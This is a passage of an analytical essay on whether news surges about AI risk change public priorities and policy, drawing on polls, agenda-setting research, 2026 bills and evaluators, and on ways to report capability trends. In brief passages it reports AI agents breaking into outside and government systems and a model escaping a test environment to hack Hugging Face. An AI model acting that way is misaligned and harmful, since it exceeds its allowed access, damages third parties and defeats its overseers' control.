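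The experiment is encouraging for reporting on slow trends, because its articles got people talking even though they had to be publishable in either week, which ruled out breaking news. But the pairs of similar weeks that the researchers found were usually quiet ones for news, and several outlets published at once. A single feature about the pace of AI in a busy week might have much less effect. A larger outlet could still draw a much bigger response. In an informal check, the researchers found that a *New York Times* story about fracking and drinking water came with a one-day rise of more than 300% in discussion of water quality.

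King and colleagues provide much better evidence of cause and effect than the Chapel Hill study, but for a different outcome. They show that news makes people discuss an issue, not that it makes people rank the issue higher. Somebody who posts about water on Twitter may still choose a candidate based on taxes. AI also wasn't one of the 11 policy areas they studied.

### Do extinction headlines crowd out other worries?

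Critics of the September coverage feared that talk of extinction would distract people from the harm AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants. They preregistered their plans before collecting the data, which makes it harder to pick a convenient result afterwards.

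Each participant saw news headlines that either presented AI as a catastrophic risk, stressed its immediate effects on society, such as bias, or stressed its benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risk made people more concerned about it, but no less concerned about immediate harms. Participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about existential risk.

This is good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction argument, in which a reader who starts worrying about extinction stops worrying about biased software. It doesn't settle what happens when priorities compete. People can become more concerned about both, but a legislative committee has limited hearing days and a newspaper has one front page. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly says the experiments leave open the effects on institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory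 attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible.

Some earlier evidence about individual news items comes from an April 2023 survey of 350 Americans by the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to raise awareness of such risks. Each person read or watched one of seven items, with 50 people per item, and answered the same questions before and after. Both times, they listed three events that might cause human extinction within a century. Of those who read an article in *The Economist*, 52% listed AI for the first time or ranked it higher afterward. The figure was around 30% for two Fox News items. Average concern rose after every item, by 0.7 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10.

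With 50 people per item, the gap between 52% and the 48% for several other items is only two people. The surveys also had no comparison group, and participants who had just read an article about AI and extinction could guess why they were being asked the same question again. The researchers didn't check whether the effect lasted a week, and they called for studies that follow people over time.

In the same surveys, the share of participants who listed AI before seeing anything rose from 6.9% in December 2022 to 12.3% in April 2023. The Existential Risk Observatory suggests that news about ChatGPT may explain the rise. But at least 80% of participants in each April survey had heard of the chatbot, and some had presumably tried it, so using it could also explain the rise.

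### What people say when pollsters ask about extinction

The best-known figure on fear of AI comes from an October 2025 poll in which 53% of Americans thought AI was likely to destroy humanity "at some point in the future" (Yahoo/YouGov, 2025). Only 20% thought this very likely, while 34% thought it somewhat likely (these add up to 54% because of rounding). The remaining 47% thought it unlikely.

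These answers probably overstate how firmly people hold the belief. The results show no "not sure" answers to this question, though 13% were unsure about AI's overall effect on humanity in the same survey. Some answers are also hard to reconcile. In the same list of predictions, 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, and 63% thought it likely that AI would become too intellectually advanced for humans to control. At least 24% must have rated both likely.

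The survey may also help explain why the fear has so little effect on priorities. While 47% expected AI to be mostly negative for humanity, only 32% expected it to be mostly negative for their own lives. People can easily believe in a danger but rank it below food prices when it has no date and mainly threatens others.

A poll taken just after Coxon's resignation gave a higher figure, but it asked a different question. SmarterArticles reports that Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults for *Politico* between 13 and 15 September 2026, and that 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity. Only 37% chose one of the two stronger answers, "significant" or "almost certain". A person who puts the chance at 10% could reasonably call that a moderate risk and also say that it's unlikely to happen, so the article's conclusion that belief "rose on cue" doesn't follow.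 Because the questions differed, the 27% in Jain's June poll also doesn't show that fear had halved since October.

YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are that AI will end the human race, so its results can be compared over time. In 2023, 46% of 20,810 adults were very or somewhat concerned, and at least four other possible causes of extinction worried more people. MarketingProfs reports that the share concerned about AI was 36% in late 2024. YouGov later found that it had risen since March 2025.

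Concern has also risen recently on two broader survey questions. Gallup asks whether people think AI does more harm than good (*Americans Cool Toward AI*, 2026). The Pew Research Center asks whether people are more concerned than excited about AI, and *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that about half are. The earlier Pew figure in the table comes from SmarterArticles.

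| What pollsters asked | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Are you concerned that AI will end the human race? | 46% in 2023 | 36% in late 2024, with a rise after March 2025 |
| Does AI do more harm than good? | 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 | 39% in 2026 |
| Are you more concerned than excited about AI? | 37% in 2021 | 52% in mid-2026 |

Fear of extinction from AI fell between 2023 and late 2024, while overall AI coverage was growing fast, so the total amount of AI news can't be driving that fear. It might follow the amount of news about extinction, which was prominent in 2023 and then faded, but testing that would require counting those stories for the same months as the polls.

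### Did September move AI up the list?

Every month, Gallup asks Americans, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" and sorts their answers, given in their own words, into categories. *Most Important Problem* (Gallup, 2026) has no separate category for AI. The nearest is "advancement of computers/technology". From January to July 2026, Gallup recorded it at less than 0.5% in every month except April, when it reached 1%.

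| Answer | July 2026 | August 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government or poor leadership | 28% | 25% | 30% |
| Cost of living or inflation | 11% | 16% | 13% |
| Immigration | 12% | 10% | 10% |
| Unemployment or jobs | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| Environment, pollution or climate change | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Computers and technology | Under 0.5% | 1% | 1% |

Technology was at 1% both in August, before the resignation, and in September. This is weak evidence that the surge had no effect, because the September interviews appear to have started on the first of the month, a week before Coxon's posts. But it makes a large, immediate rise unlikely. If half the interviews came after 8 September and AI had jumped to 10% in those, the monthly figure would have been about 5 or 6%. Rounding could hide a rise of a point or so, and a slower rise would show up only in October or November.

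Some worries about AI may be counted under other categories, such as unemployment for people who fear losing a job to AI. Even so, unemployment and technology together came to only about 2% in September. People also gave only about 1.3 answers each on average, so an issue can matter to millions of people who never name it.

SmarterArticles goes further and argues that after the September warnings, "Nothing happened". It cites AI's absence from a Gallup list of worries and a London protest that drew only about 300 people, though the organisers called it the largest ever held about AI safety. But the list dates from March 2026 and the protest from February, before the surge, so neither can show what the surge changed. They only show how little public concern had turned into action by then.

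The longer record fits a simple theory of agenda-setting even less well. AI's share of *Wall Street Journal* articles grew enormously after 2022, yet hardly anyone in 2026 named technology as the main problem. One possible reason is that so much of the coverage was about companies and their products. McCombs and Shaw, by contrast, studied issues that candidates were arguing about and that voters wanted the government to deal with. A reader who sees many stories about chatbot launches may well decide that AI is important to business without seeing it as a problem the government should solve.

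### Is steady coverage better than one surge?

Whether a year of regular stories raises salience more than two weeks of saturation depends on how people respond to extra stories. King and colleagues' results seem to favor regular coverage, since each batch of articles stopped having an effect within a week and only new articles could have kept the discussion going. But they don't show that steady coverage has a larger total effect.

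Suppose news outlets publish 100 stories, either all in one week or ten a week for ten weeks. The table gives the total effect under three assumptions, in arbitrary units that are comparable only within a row.

| How people respond to a week's stories | All 100 in one week | Ten a week for ten weeks |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the number of stories | 100 | 100 |
| With diminishing returns (the square root of the number) | 10 | 32 |
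| In proportion, but only if there are at least 50 | 100 | 0 |

Steady coverage would raise public concern more than a surge if the first few stories in a week have most of the effect, but a surge would raise it more if people notice an issue only when it is all over the news. Both are plausible, and the second may better describe people who don't follow the news closely. The 2017 experiment didn't test which is right because it used about the same number of articles each time.

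None of the AI studies tests this either. Hoes and Gilardi compared kinds of headline, not publishing schedules, and the Existential Risk Observatory showed each person a single item. A direct test would randomly divide regular readers of a news site into three groups. One group would get a story about the pace of AI every week for three months, another would get all of the same stories in one week, and the third would get none. Some months later, the researchers would ask everyone Gallup's question without mentioning AI first.

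Years of regular news coverage don't guarantee that the public will rank an issue among its top concerns. Newspapers have covered climate change every month for more than two decades, yet in September 2026 only 1% of Americans named the environment, pollution or climate change as the most important problem. American coverage had been falling for several years by then, and the figure might have been even lower without any coverage.

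### Fatigue and avoidance

More coverage could also put people off. Downs blamed declining interest on boredom, discouragement and a sense of threat, and a risk of extinction that an individual reader can do nothing about seems likely to produce all three.

Publishing more stories about AI risk could lead people to read fewer of them. Suppose an outlet publishes ten a month and the average subscriber reads 20% of them, or two stories. If the outlet doubles its output to 20 and weary subscribers read only 8%, the average falls to 1.6. The least interested readers are also likely to give up first, so the extra stories would mostly reach people who were already concerned.

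McCombs and Shaw found a small sign of something similar in 1968. They noted how emotionally each voter talked about the issue that mattered most to them, and asked whether the voter had come across anything about it in the past day. Among voters with a strong interest in politics, 36% of the more emotional ones had read about their issue in a newspaper, compared with 58% of the calmer ones. The groups contained only 25 and 12 people, and the feelings were about being for or against something rather than about fear. Still, the result suggests that making people feel strongly about an issue won't necessarily make them follow it.

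The experiments on AI headlines can't detect this kind of avoidance, because the participants had agreed to look at whatever the researchers showed them. In ordinary life, someone upset by a headline about extinction can scroll past it. King and colleagues' experiment is more realistic in this respect, since people were free to ignore the articles. But no outlet published articles for the experiment often enough for its readers to get tired of the subject. The researchers had spread the work across many outlets so that none would have to change its normal character.

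## Do bursts of attention lead to action on alignment?

Politicians can act on an issue that few voters rank as a priority, and several responded within days of Jacob Coxon's resignation. By early December 2026 Congress had passed no law on frontier AI, but six companies had signed an agreement with the White House, and Anthropic and OpenAI had brought in outside evaluators. Much of this had started before September, so the order of events matters in judging whether the attention led to action.

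### Policy windows and what they leave behind

The political scientist John Kingdon proposed in 1984 that policy changes when three separate streams meet. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) describes the three: people come to see a condition as a problem, specialists work out solutions (often years before anyone is interested in them), and the political mood shifts, for example after an election. When all three line up, a policy window opens briefly and politicians can adopt a proposal.

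Most policy windows close before anyone uses them, because attention fades faster than officials can design a solution from scratch. If Kingdon is right, a burst of attention to AI should therefore mostly help bills that somebody has already drafted.

Thomas Birkland studied focusing events, which can open a window. A focusing event is a sudden, visible event that draws the public and policymakers to a problem at the same time, and that either does harm or reveals that greater harm is possible. *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, an encyclopedia article, adds that such events work differently at different times and in different policy areas. Coxon's resignation was sudden and very visible, but it hurt nobody, so it qualifies only as a sign of possible future harm. An AI agent that breaks into another company's computers fits the definition better.

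In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones argue that a small circle of officials, companies and experts runs most policy areas for years with little outside interest. Then attention surges, outsiders get involved and a lot changes quickly. The agencies and rules from that period outlast the attention, much as Downs thought, but Baumgartner and Jones argue that they also reflect the mood in which politicians created them. American enthusiasm for nuclear power in the 1950s led to institutions that promoted the industry, and a later wave of criticism helped to break them up. A burst of excitement about AI could likewise lead to bodies with little interest in alignment.

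The attention that followed ChatGPT is an early test of this theory. According to the newsletter The Option Space, it helped bring about amendments to the European Union's AI Act and new AI Safety Institutes in several countries, but no binding international agreement. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes how the US government later came to oppose state rules on frontier AI, and how international summits moved from safety towards investment. The American institute survived, renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and a bill that members of Congress drafted in late 2026 would give it wide powers. These events fit Baumgartner and Jones's account fairly well, although an institution can survive for years without achieving much.

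### Who gains when nobody is watching

Culpepper (2011), in *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, argues that business usually wins when rules are written without public attention, as many are. The book examines the rules on hostile takeovers, in which one company buys another against its managers' wishes. Takeovers can cost thousands of jobs, but the public rarely follows the rules that govern them. Parties and legislatures mostly stayed out, and organised managers got their way through skilled lobbying and legislators' deference rather than campaign donations. A chapter of the book, Culpepper (2012), in *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, states the thesis as "business power goes down as political salience goes up". Culpepper (2021), in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, judged that quiet politics remained strong despite noisier, more populist times.

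AI companies lobby quietly too. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises Politico's report of 16 October that Anthropic had shown lawmakers a confidential draft. The draft would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The draft would also override some state AI laws. Anthropic confirmed the draft and said it had advocated the proposals in it since June, so the ideas were already public.

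Safety advocates might also gain from quiet, since they too have specialist knowledge that most legislators lack. In 2024, California's SB 1047 caused a national argument and the governor vetoed it. A narrower successor, SB 53, attracted less attention and became law the following year. The lower attention may have helped SB 53 pass, but the bill also asked less of the companies, as Culpepper's theory would predict, and one pair of bills can't show which mattered more.

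### Before and after 8 September

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2025 | California's governor signs SB 53 |
| December 2025 | New York's governor signs the RAISE Act |
| April 2026 | Anthropic announces its Mythos model, which has exceptional cyber capabilities |
| June 2026 | President Trump signs an order on voluntary sharing of frontier models |
| July 2026 | Illinois's governor signs SB 315, and House members introduce the FRONTIER Act |
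| 8 September 2026 | Coxon announces his resignation |
| September 2026 | Senator Sanders and Representative Casar introduce the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
| 29 September 2026 | Six companies sign the White House accord |
| 15 October 2026 | Anthropic announces embedded evaluators |
| 3 November 2026 | Voters decide local ballot measures on data centres |
| Mid-November 2026 | OpenAI announces embedded assessors |
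| Early December 2026 | The SAFE AI Act draft, the MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act are all on the table |

The September surge can't have caused the three state laws, because all of them came before it. Washington's attitude had also begun to change by then. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a "remarkable shift" in the policy debate after the Mythos announcement, especially among Trump administration officials who had spent months dismissing such concerns. This was an exception to the general neglect of capability gains, though the gain was large and obviously relevant to national security. The change was uneven. Fortune (2026) reports that Trump cancelled a signing event for an order in May because he thought the order might threaten America's lead over China, then signed a version in June without a ceremony.

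Congress was also already working on bills. In July, a Republican and a Democrat introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would have required independent audits and transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Two days after Coxon's posts, Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill the following week, which they could hardly have negotiated in two days. On 14 September, Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described what may be the same draft, which included a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models. This fits Kingdon's theory that a policy window helps proposals that already exist.

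None of the federal proposals, including the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, was law in early December. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, counted three serious ones: FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE. SAFE was still a discussion draft, whose sponsors had published an outline on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Congress has introduced many AI bills and enacted few (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*).

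Less than three months is also too short for a fair test. SB 53 and the RAISE Act each took about nine months from introduction to signature. At that speed, a bill started on 8 September would become law in June 2027, and Congress is usually slower than a state legislature. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then has to start again. A better test will be whether sponsors reintroduce these bills in the new Congress and whether committees vote on them.

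### What did the surge change?

The campaign for the November midterm elections and a series of security failures could also explain what politicians did that autumn. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, presents the White House accord as a response to "the most alarming run of AI safety failures yet" and doesn't mention Coxon. OpenAI's agents had recently got into outside systems, including government ones, which is a more obvious reason for a government to act than a resignation.

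The accord was a one-page voluntary pact that called for internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. Trump described it as "morally binding". Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies instead of regulating them. On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026)), a quick action that did nothing for alignment.

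Work on the accord continued after news coverage faded. A federal task force began operating in October and told companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). In December, it agreed dates with them for a set of commitments (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By 31 December, each company is to set up an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. By 31 January, it is to have minimum internal standards and aim to hold a board committee review. The auditors have no deadline for finishing. Still, Baumgartner and Jones would count a task force with a timetable among the things that can outlast a burst of attention.

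The content of the bills may be better evidence of the surge's influence than their timing. Both the broad House draft from which FRONTIER came and the Senate draft of mid-September would have overridden some state AI laws. None of the three December proposals overrides stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". The proposals are also tougher than Anthropic's confidential draft. Culpepper's theory would predict this if the public had started to care more. But the December proposals had different sponsors, and Democrats had won the midterms in between.

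The surge probably sped up and strengthened work already under way. Nobody can say by how much, because the surge reached every comparable legislature that autumn.

### Executives' promises and outside evaluators

Dario Amodei's first essay calling for a slowdown has the clearest connection to the surge. He published it the weekend after Coxon's posts, which he largely agreed with. It proposed three steps: evaluators inside companies, joint efforts by democratic governments and industry to govern the pace of AI, and coordination with China alongside continued export controls. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both responded favourably.

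Even here, some of the ideas predated the surge. According to The Decoder, an earlier Anthropic framework would have required developers to hire an independent evaluator and publish a risk report at least every six months. The July letter from AI company employees had also asked for tools to pace development. The surge seems to have led one company to commit to what had been proposed for all developers.

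That company acted on the commitment within about five weeks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says six people from METR would get access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication delays. These evaluators may see problems that an outsider would miss, but neither company has to stop a project because an evaluator objects.

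There is less sign that anyone slowed down. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, an unusually large gain, two months after Amodei's essay. The company had probably done much of the work on the model before September, so the release doesn't prove bad faith. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, warned from the beginning that other forces were still pushing the industry to accelerate. A company that slows down alone risks losing customers, while hosting six evaluators costs it very little, so it makes sense that companies started with the evaluators.

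In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) accepts that voluntary steps are not enough and proposes legislation, including speed limits to prevent AI from taking over AI research entirely. He still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. Karpf objects that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares, and that nobody should trust its chief executive to set the pace. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that by December the proposals had met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

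### Which measures concern alignment?

A law can regulate AI companies strictly but do little to make AI systems pursue what people intend. The table sorts the main measures by how they might help with this. The details of the state laws come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), and those of the ban come from an article in *Reason* magazine.

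| Measure | Main requirement | Possible effect on alignment |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 15 days | Outsiders learn more about developers' methods and failures |
| RAISE Act, New York | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours | As for SB 53 |
| SB 315, Illinois | Annual independent audits from 2028 | Outsiders check developers' safety work |
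| FRONTIER Act, revised | Evaluations and a power to block models, but no binding federal safety standards | Evaluations may reveal a misaligned model |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before release | Regulators may hold back a misaligned model |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Safety standards, liability for unintended actions, possible limits on capability growth | Developers have a reason to invest in alignment, and researchers get more time |
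| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Ban on superintelligence, pause on advanced development | Avoids the hardest case without solving it |

Current and upcoming laws mostly require disclosure and checks. Disclosure can help indirectly, since a developer that must publish its plans may improve them to avoid embarrassment. Audits and approvals go further, but they depend on alignment research that doesn't fully exist yet, because a regulator can reject a misaligned model only if someone can tell that it is misaligned.

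SAFE comes closest to addressing misalignment. It would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against other people, and misalignment more or less means unintended action. If a developer faced a 1% chance each year of an incident that does $10 billion of damage, liability would cost it $100 million a year on average, so it would be worth spending up to that much each year to remove the risk. The incentive fails for human extinction, though, because nobody would be left to sue.

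The SAFE draft would also let CAISI require companies to keep capability growth within set bounds and maintain meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this could effectively ban fully automated AI research. Their main complaint is that most of the measures would take 18 months to take effect. At 14 points a year, Epoch AI's capability index would rise 21 points in that time, slightly more than the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model much sooner, but only after someone had recognised the emergency.

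### Data centres on the ballot

Opponents of data centres got much clearer results. On 3 November, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures and sided against data centres in nearly all of them, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) reports that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, and that opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

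A resident could imagine fairly well the burden a data centre would place on them, and could vote directly on a restriction without waiting for a committee to schedule a hearing. Alignment, by contrast, benefits everyone, including people who aren't born yet, and a town can't get an aligned model by voting for one.

The results are less representative than they look, because campaigners hold votes where they expect to win. But national polls also found strong opposition to local data centres, so where the votes were held can't fully explain the results.

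Culpepper's theory can explain why these votes turned out differently from the White House accord. It holds that business loses power when the public cares about an issue, which heavy coverage alone does not ensure. Coverage of AI risk was extremely heavy in September, but hardly any Americans named technology as the country's main problem that month, and companies got a voluntary pact that they could largely carry out themselves. People did care about data centres near their homes, and the industry lost on that issue.

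Local victories against data centres do little for alignment. They might slow AI development slightly, but a company can often build in another county, and a resident worried about the water supply has no particular reason to want better alignment research.

### Waiting for a warning

Some people expect a harmful but limited AI incident, often called a warning shot, to prompt the action on alignment that resignations and essays haven't. It would fully qualify as a focusing event because it would have real victims and people wouldn't have to imagine the danger.

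Bursts of attention do sometimes lead to laws. Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on the American drug industry since 1959 without getting a law passed. In July 1962, the *Washington Post* reported how an official had kept thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects abroad, off the American market. President Kennedy signed a much stricter drug law that October. But Kefauver already had a bill, and the cause of the injuries was clear. Regulators could also demand trials that drug companies knew how to run, while no equivalent trial exists yet for alignment.

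A smaller AI case had a weaker result, quickly producing a bill but apparently not enough support to get it far. In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Framework Podcast (2026) reports that two members of Congress introduced a bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act within days. Five months later, the bill wasn't among the three that Hashim and colleagues considered serious.

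In *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry*, Elmore (2025) calls the hope for such incidents a "fantasy" of gaining support without effort. Elmore argues that people won't automatically draw the right conclusion from a disaster, so campaigners have to persuade them beforehand. People could see an AI accident as a reason to increase surveillance of users, or to beat China to a safer model, as easily as a reason to slow down.

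If Anyone Builds It's *Will there be warning shots?* raises a more technical problem. Investigators can usually work out what failed in a plane crash, but when an AI system misbehaves, the developer tends to retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out exactly what went wrong. The incident then looks solved, and the pressure goes away before anyone has learned much. Embedded evaluators could help if they can see the investigation as well as the finished fix.

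Waiting for an incident also assumes that the first serious one will be small enough to recover from. It might be, but the people most worried about misalignment are worried partly because they doubt it.

### Hasty or polarised law

Haste has been a smaller problem than inaction so far, since Congress has passed nothing. Critics of bursts of attention worry that politicians under sudden pressure will pass bad laws, but the measures that did come quickly, such as the accord, were vague rather than reckless. FRONTIER grew out of a longer draft its sponsors had published before the surge, and SAFE's 18-month delay suggests that its drafters may have been too patient.

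The concern that attention polarises the issue is harder to dismiss. Ted Cruz and Bernie Sanders both took Coxon's warning seriously in September, but by December SAFE was the only bill with sponsors from both parties, and it had just one Republican. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who had helped introduce FRONTIER in July, had not formally joined the revised version, though its Democratic sponsor was still talking to him. David Sacks, a Trump adviser, dismissed Amodei's legislative plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. The attention may not have caused this division, since an election campaign would have divided the parties somewhat anyway. But the division matters because, to turn these bills into law in 2027, Democrats would need either Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto.

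## What could keep a slow trend in the news?

Resignations and security failures are unpredictable, and the coverage that follows them may tell readers little about how fast models are improving. Four changes might bring the trend back into the news more often: measurements on fixed dates, clear thresholds, comparisons with year-old models, and more specialist reporters. None of these seems to have been tested directly on AI news, so the case for each depends on evidence from elsewhere.

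### Measurements on fixed dates

Unemployment stays in the news largely because a new figure comes out on a known day. The timing of AI figures mostly depends on the companies. New scores on Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* usually follow model launches, when the companies are promoting their products. METR (2026) dates its observations about Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 to 23 September, but its summary came out on 9 November, the day Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. If a figure came out in a week without a launch, a reporter could write about the trend rather than a new product.

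METR may be moving towards regular publication, since it issued the November update by Kinniment and colleagues as its capability report for the fourth quarter of 2026. But regular publication doesn't guarantee coverage. Epoch AI (2026) counted 107 notable mentions of its work in media and reports in 2025, about two a week and twice as many as in 2024. That count includes reports by bodies such as the US Federal Reserve and covers everything Epoch publishes, including its research on data centres. Its capabilities index existed only for the last three months of that year. METR's findings have reached the Associated Press and a local radio station's website, but there seems to be no count of METR's coverage or of coverage of Stanford University's annual AI Index.

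Incident reports, which new state laws require from large AI developers, could supply another regular figure if regulators published the totals every quarter. The OECD monitor can't do this yet because it mostly lists incidents that journalists have already covered. The OECD plans to add court rulings and regulators' decisions, which would help. Totals could still mislead readers. If AI use doubled in a year and incident reports rose by 50%, the headline would be about a rise, even though reported incidents per use had fallen by a quarter.

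A scheduled figure also needs to be newsworthy, and a published forecast helps by giving readers something to compare it with. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that by the end of the year the best model would have a time horizon of about 24 hours on METR's software tasks. By early March, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours, up from about five for a model released two and a half months earlier. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called the January forecasts "much too conservative". A reader who knew the forecast could tell that 12 hours was surprisingly high.

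The same estimate shows how a regularly published figure could mislead. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test the model properly. A newspaper that printed "12 hours" in March and a slightly lower number in June might report a decline that never happened.

The biggest weakness of an AI progress figure is probably that no powerful institution has to make decisions based on it, as institutions do with inflation figures. Legislators could change that by requiring a public hearing whenever measured progress over a year exceeded a set rate. This would make the figure more newsworthy, but also give AI companies a stronger reason to influence how evaluators calculate it.

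### Frozen or not frozen

A clear threshold turns a gradual change into an event with a date. It may also make the change seem bigger to readers. *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (Liu, Snell and colleagues, 2025) tested this with lakes that freeze over in some winters but not in others.

In the main experiment, American participants learned about a fictional town where people skate on the lake in winter. Half saw a graph of the town's average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019. The others saw a graph that showed only whether the lake had frozen each year. Both graphs in each of the 18 pairs had the same correlation with time, so neither group saw a stronger trend. Participants then rated how much climate change had affected the town, from 1 to 10.

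| Experiment | Participants analysed | Temperature graph | Lake graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional town, average impact rating | 766 | 6.6 | 7.5 |
| Five real lakes, average impact rating | 235 | 6.7 | 7.8 |
| Fictional town, share who saw a sudden change | 392 | 56% | 73% |

The difference in the main experiment is a modest 0.4 standard deviations. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who saw the lake graph would give a higher rating than one who saw the temperature graph about 61% of the time. The effect held up in several repeat experiments, including one that added a trend line to the temperature graph. People who saw the lake graph even thought the temperature had changed more than people who saw the temperature graph did.

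The third experiment helps to explain why. The researchers had generated both graphs with a constant rate of change, but people were more likely to think they saw a sudden change in the lake graph, and they agreed more about when it had happened. A mild winter on a temperature graph looks like ordinary variation, but a run of winters without ice looks like a lasting change. Emotion also seems to play some part. When the trend was unclear, labels such as "froze" made people see more impact than labels giving a temperature, but the wording made little difference when the trend was clear.

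So part of the extra impact comes from a mistake. Liu and colleagues recommend showing the continuous graph alongside the yes-or-no one where possible, so that people also see the gradual trend. They don't know whether the effect lasts, since the study took about two minutes and participants gave their ratings right after seeing a single graph. The experiments measured how people read a graph, so they can't show whether editors would run more stories about thresholds or whether readers would rank the issue higher among their concerns.

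### When can AI do a day's work?

The equivalent for AI might be the first model to complete a day-long task reliably. Most readers know what a day's work is, and the milestone would have a date, so it would suit a newspaper much better than "174 on the index". But someone would have to define "reliably".

Suppose a working day is eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 passed that mark in early 2026 on METR's estimate of 12 hours, but the lower end of the estimate, 5.3 hours, falls short of it. The 12 hours also refers to tasks that the model completes only half the time, which few employers would call reliable. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, gives METR's figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at a 50% success rate and 25 minutes at 80%. If later models had the same ratio between the two, and time horizons doubled every seven months, a model would reach eight hours at 80% about 17 months after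 one had reached it at 50%. Two newspapers could therefore have good grounds for announcing the same milestone almost a year and a half apart.

Which model passes a threshold also depends on the subject being scored. When GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, Lee reported that it scored 166 overall, 170 on mathematics and 164 on software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 overall but 167 on software engineering. With a threshold of 165, only Astra passed overall and only Fable passed on software engineering.

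A series of thresholds, such as an hour, a day, a week and a month, would produce more than one story. But the steps between them may not be equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Steady improvement would therefore pass the early thresholds quickly and the later ones slowly, and reporters might wrongly conclude that progress had stalled.

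Most of these problems are smaller if an evaluator sets the definition in advance. The definition could require an 80% success rate on 100 unpublished tasks that take skilled people about eight hours each. A model would need to complete about 88 of the 100 for the evaluator to be reasonably sure that its true success rate was at least 80%. The 80% threshold would still be arbitrary, but nobody could choose it afterwards to suit a favourite model.

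### The same task, a year apart

Reporters can compare a new model with a year-old one in any launch story, whether or not the new model has crossed a threshold. A gain over a year is also easier to distinguish from measurement error. Suppose an index rises 14 points a year and each score has a margin of error of 2.5 points either way. If the errors are independent, the gap between two scores has a margin of about 3.5 points. A gain of 3.5 points over three months could then be anywhere from 0 to 7 points, while a gain of 14 points over a year would be between 10.5 and 17.5. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a new version of Epoch AI's method that improves on this rough calculation by giving better-justified margins and allowing direct comparisons between models.

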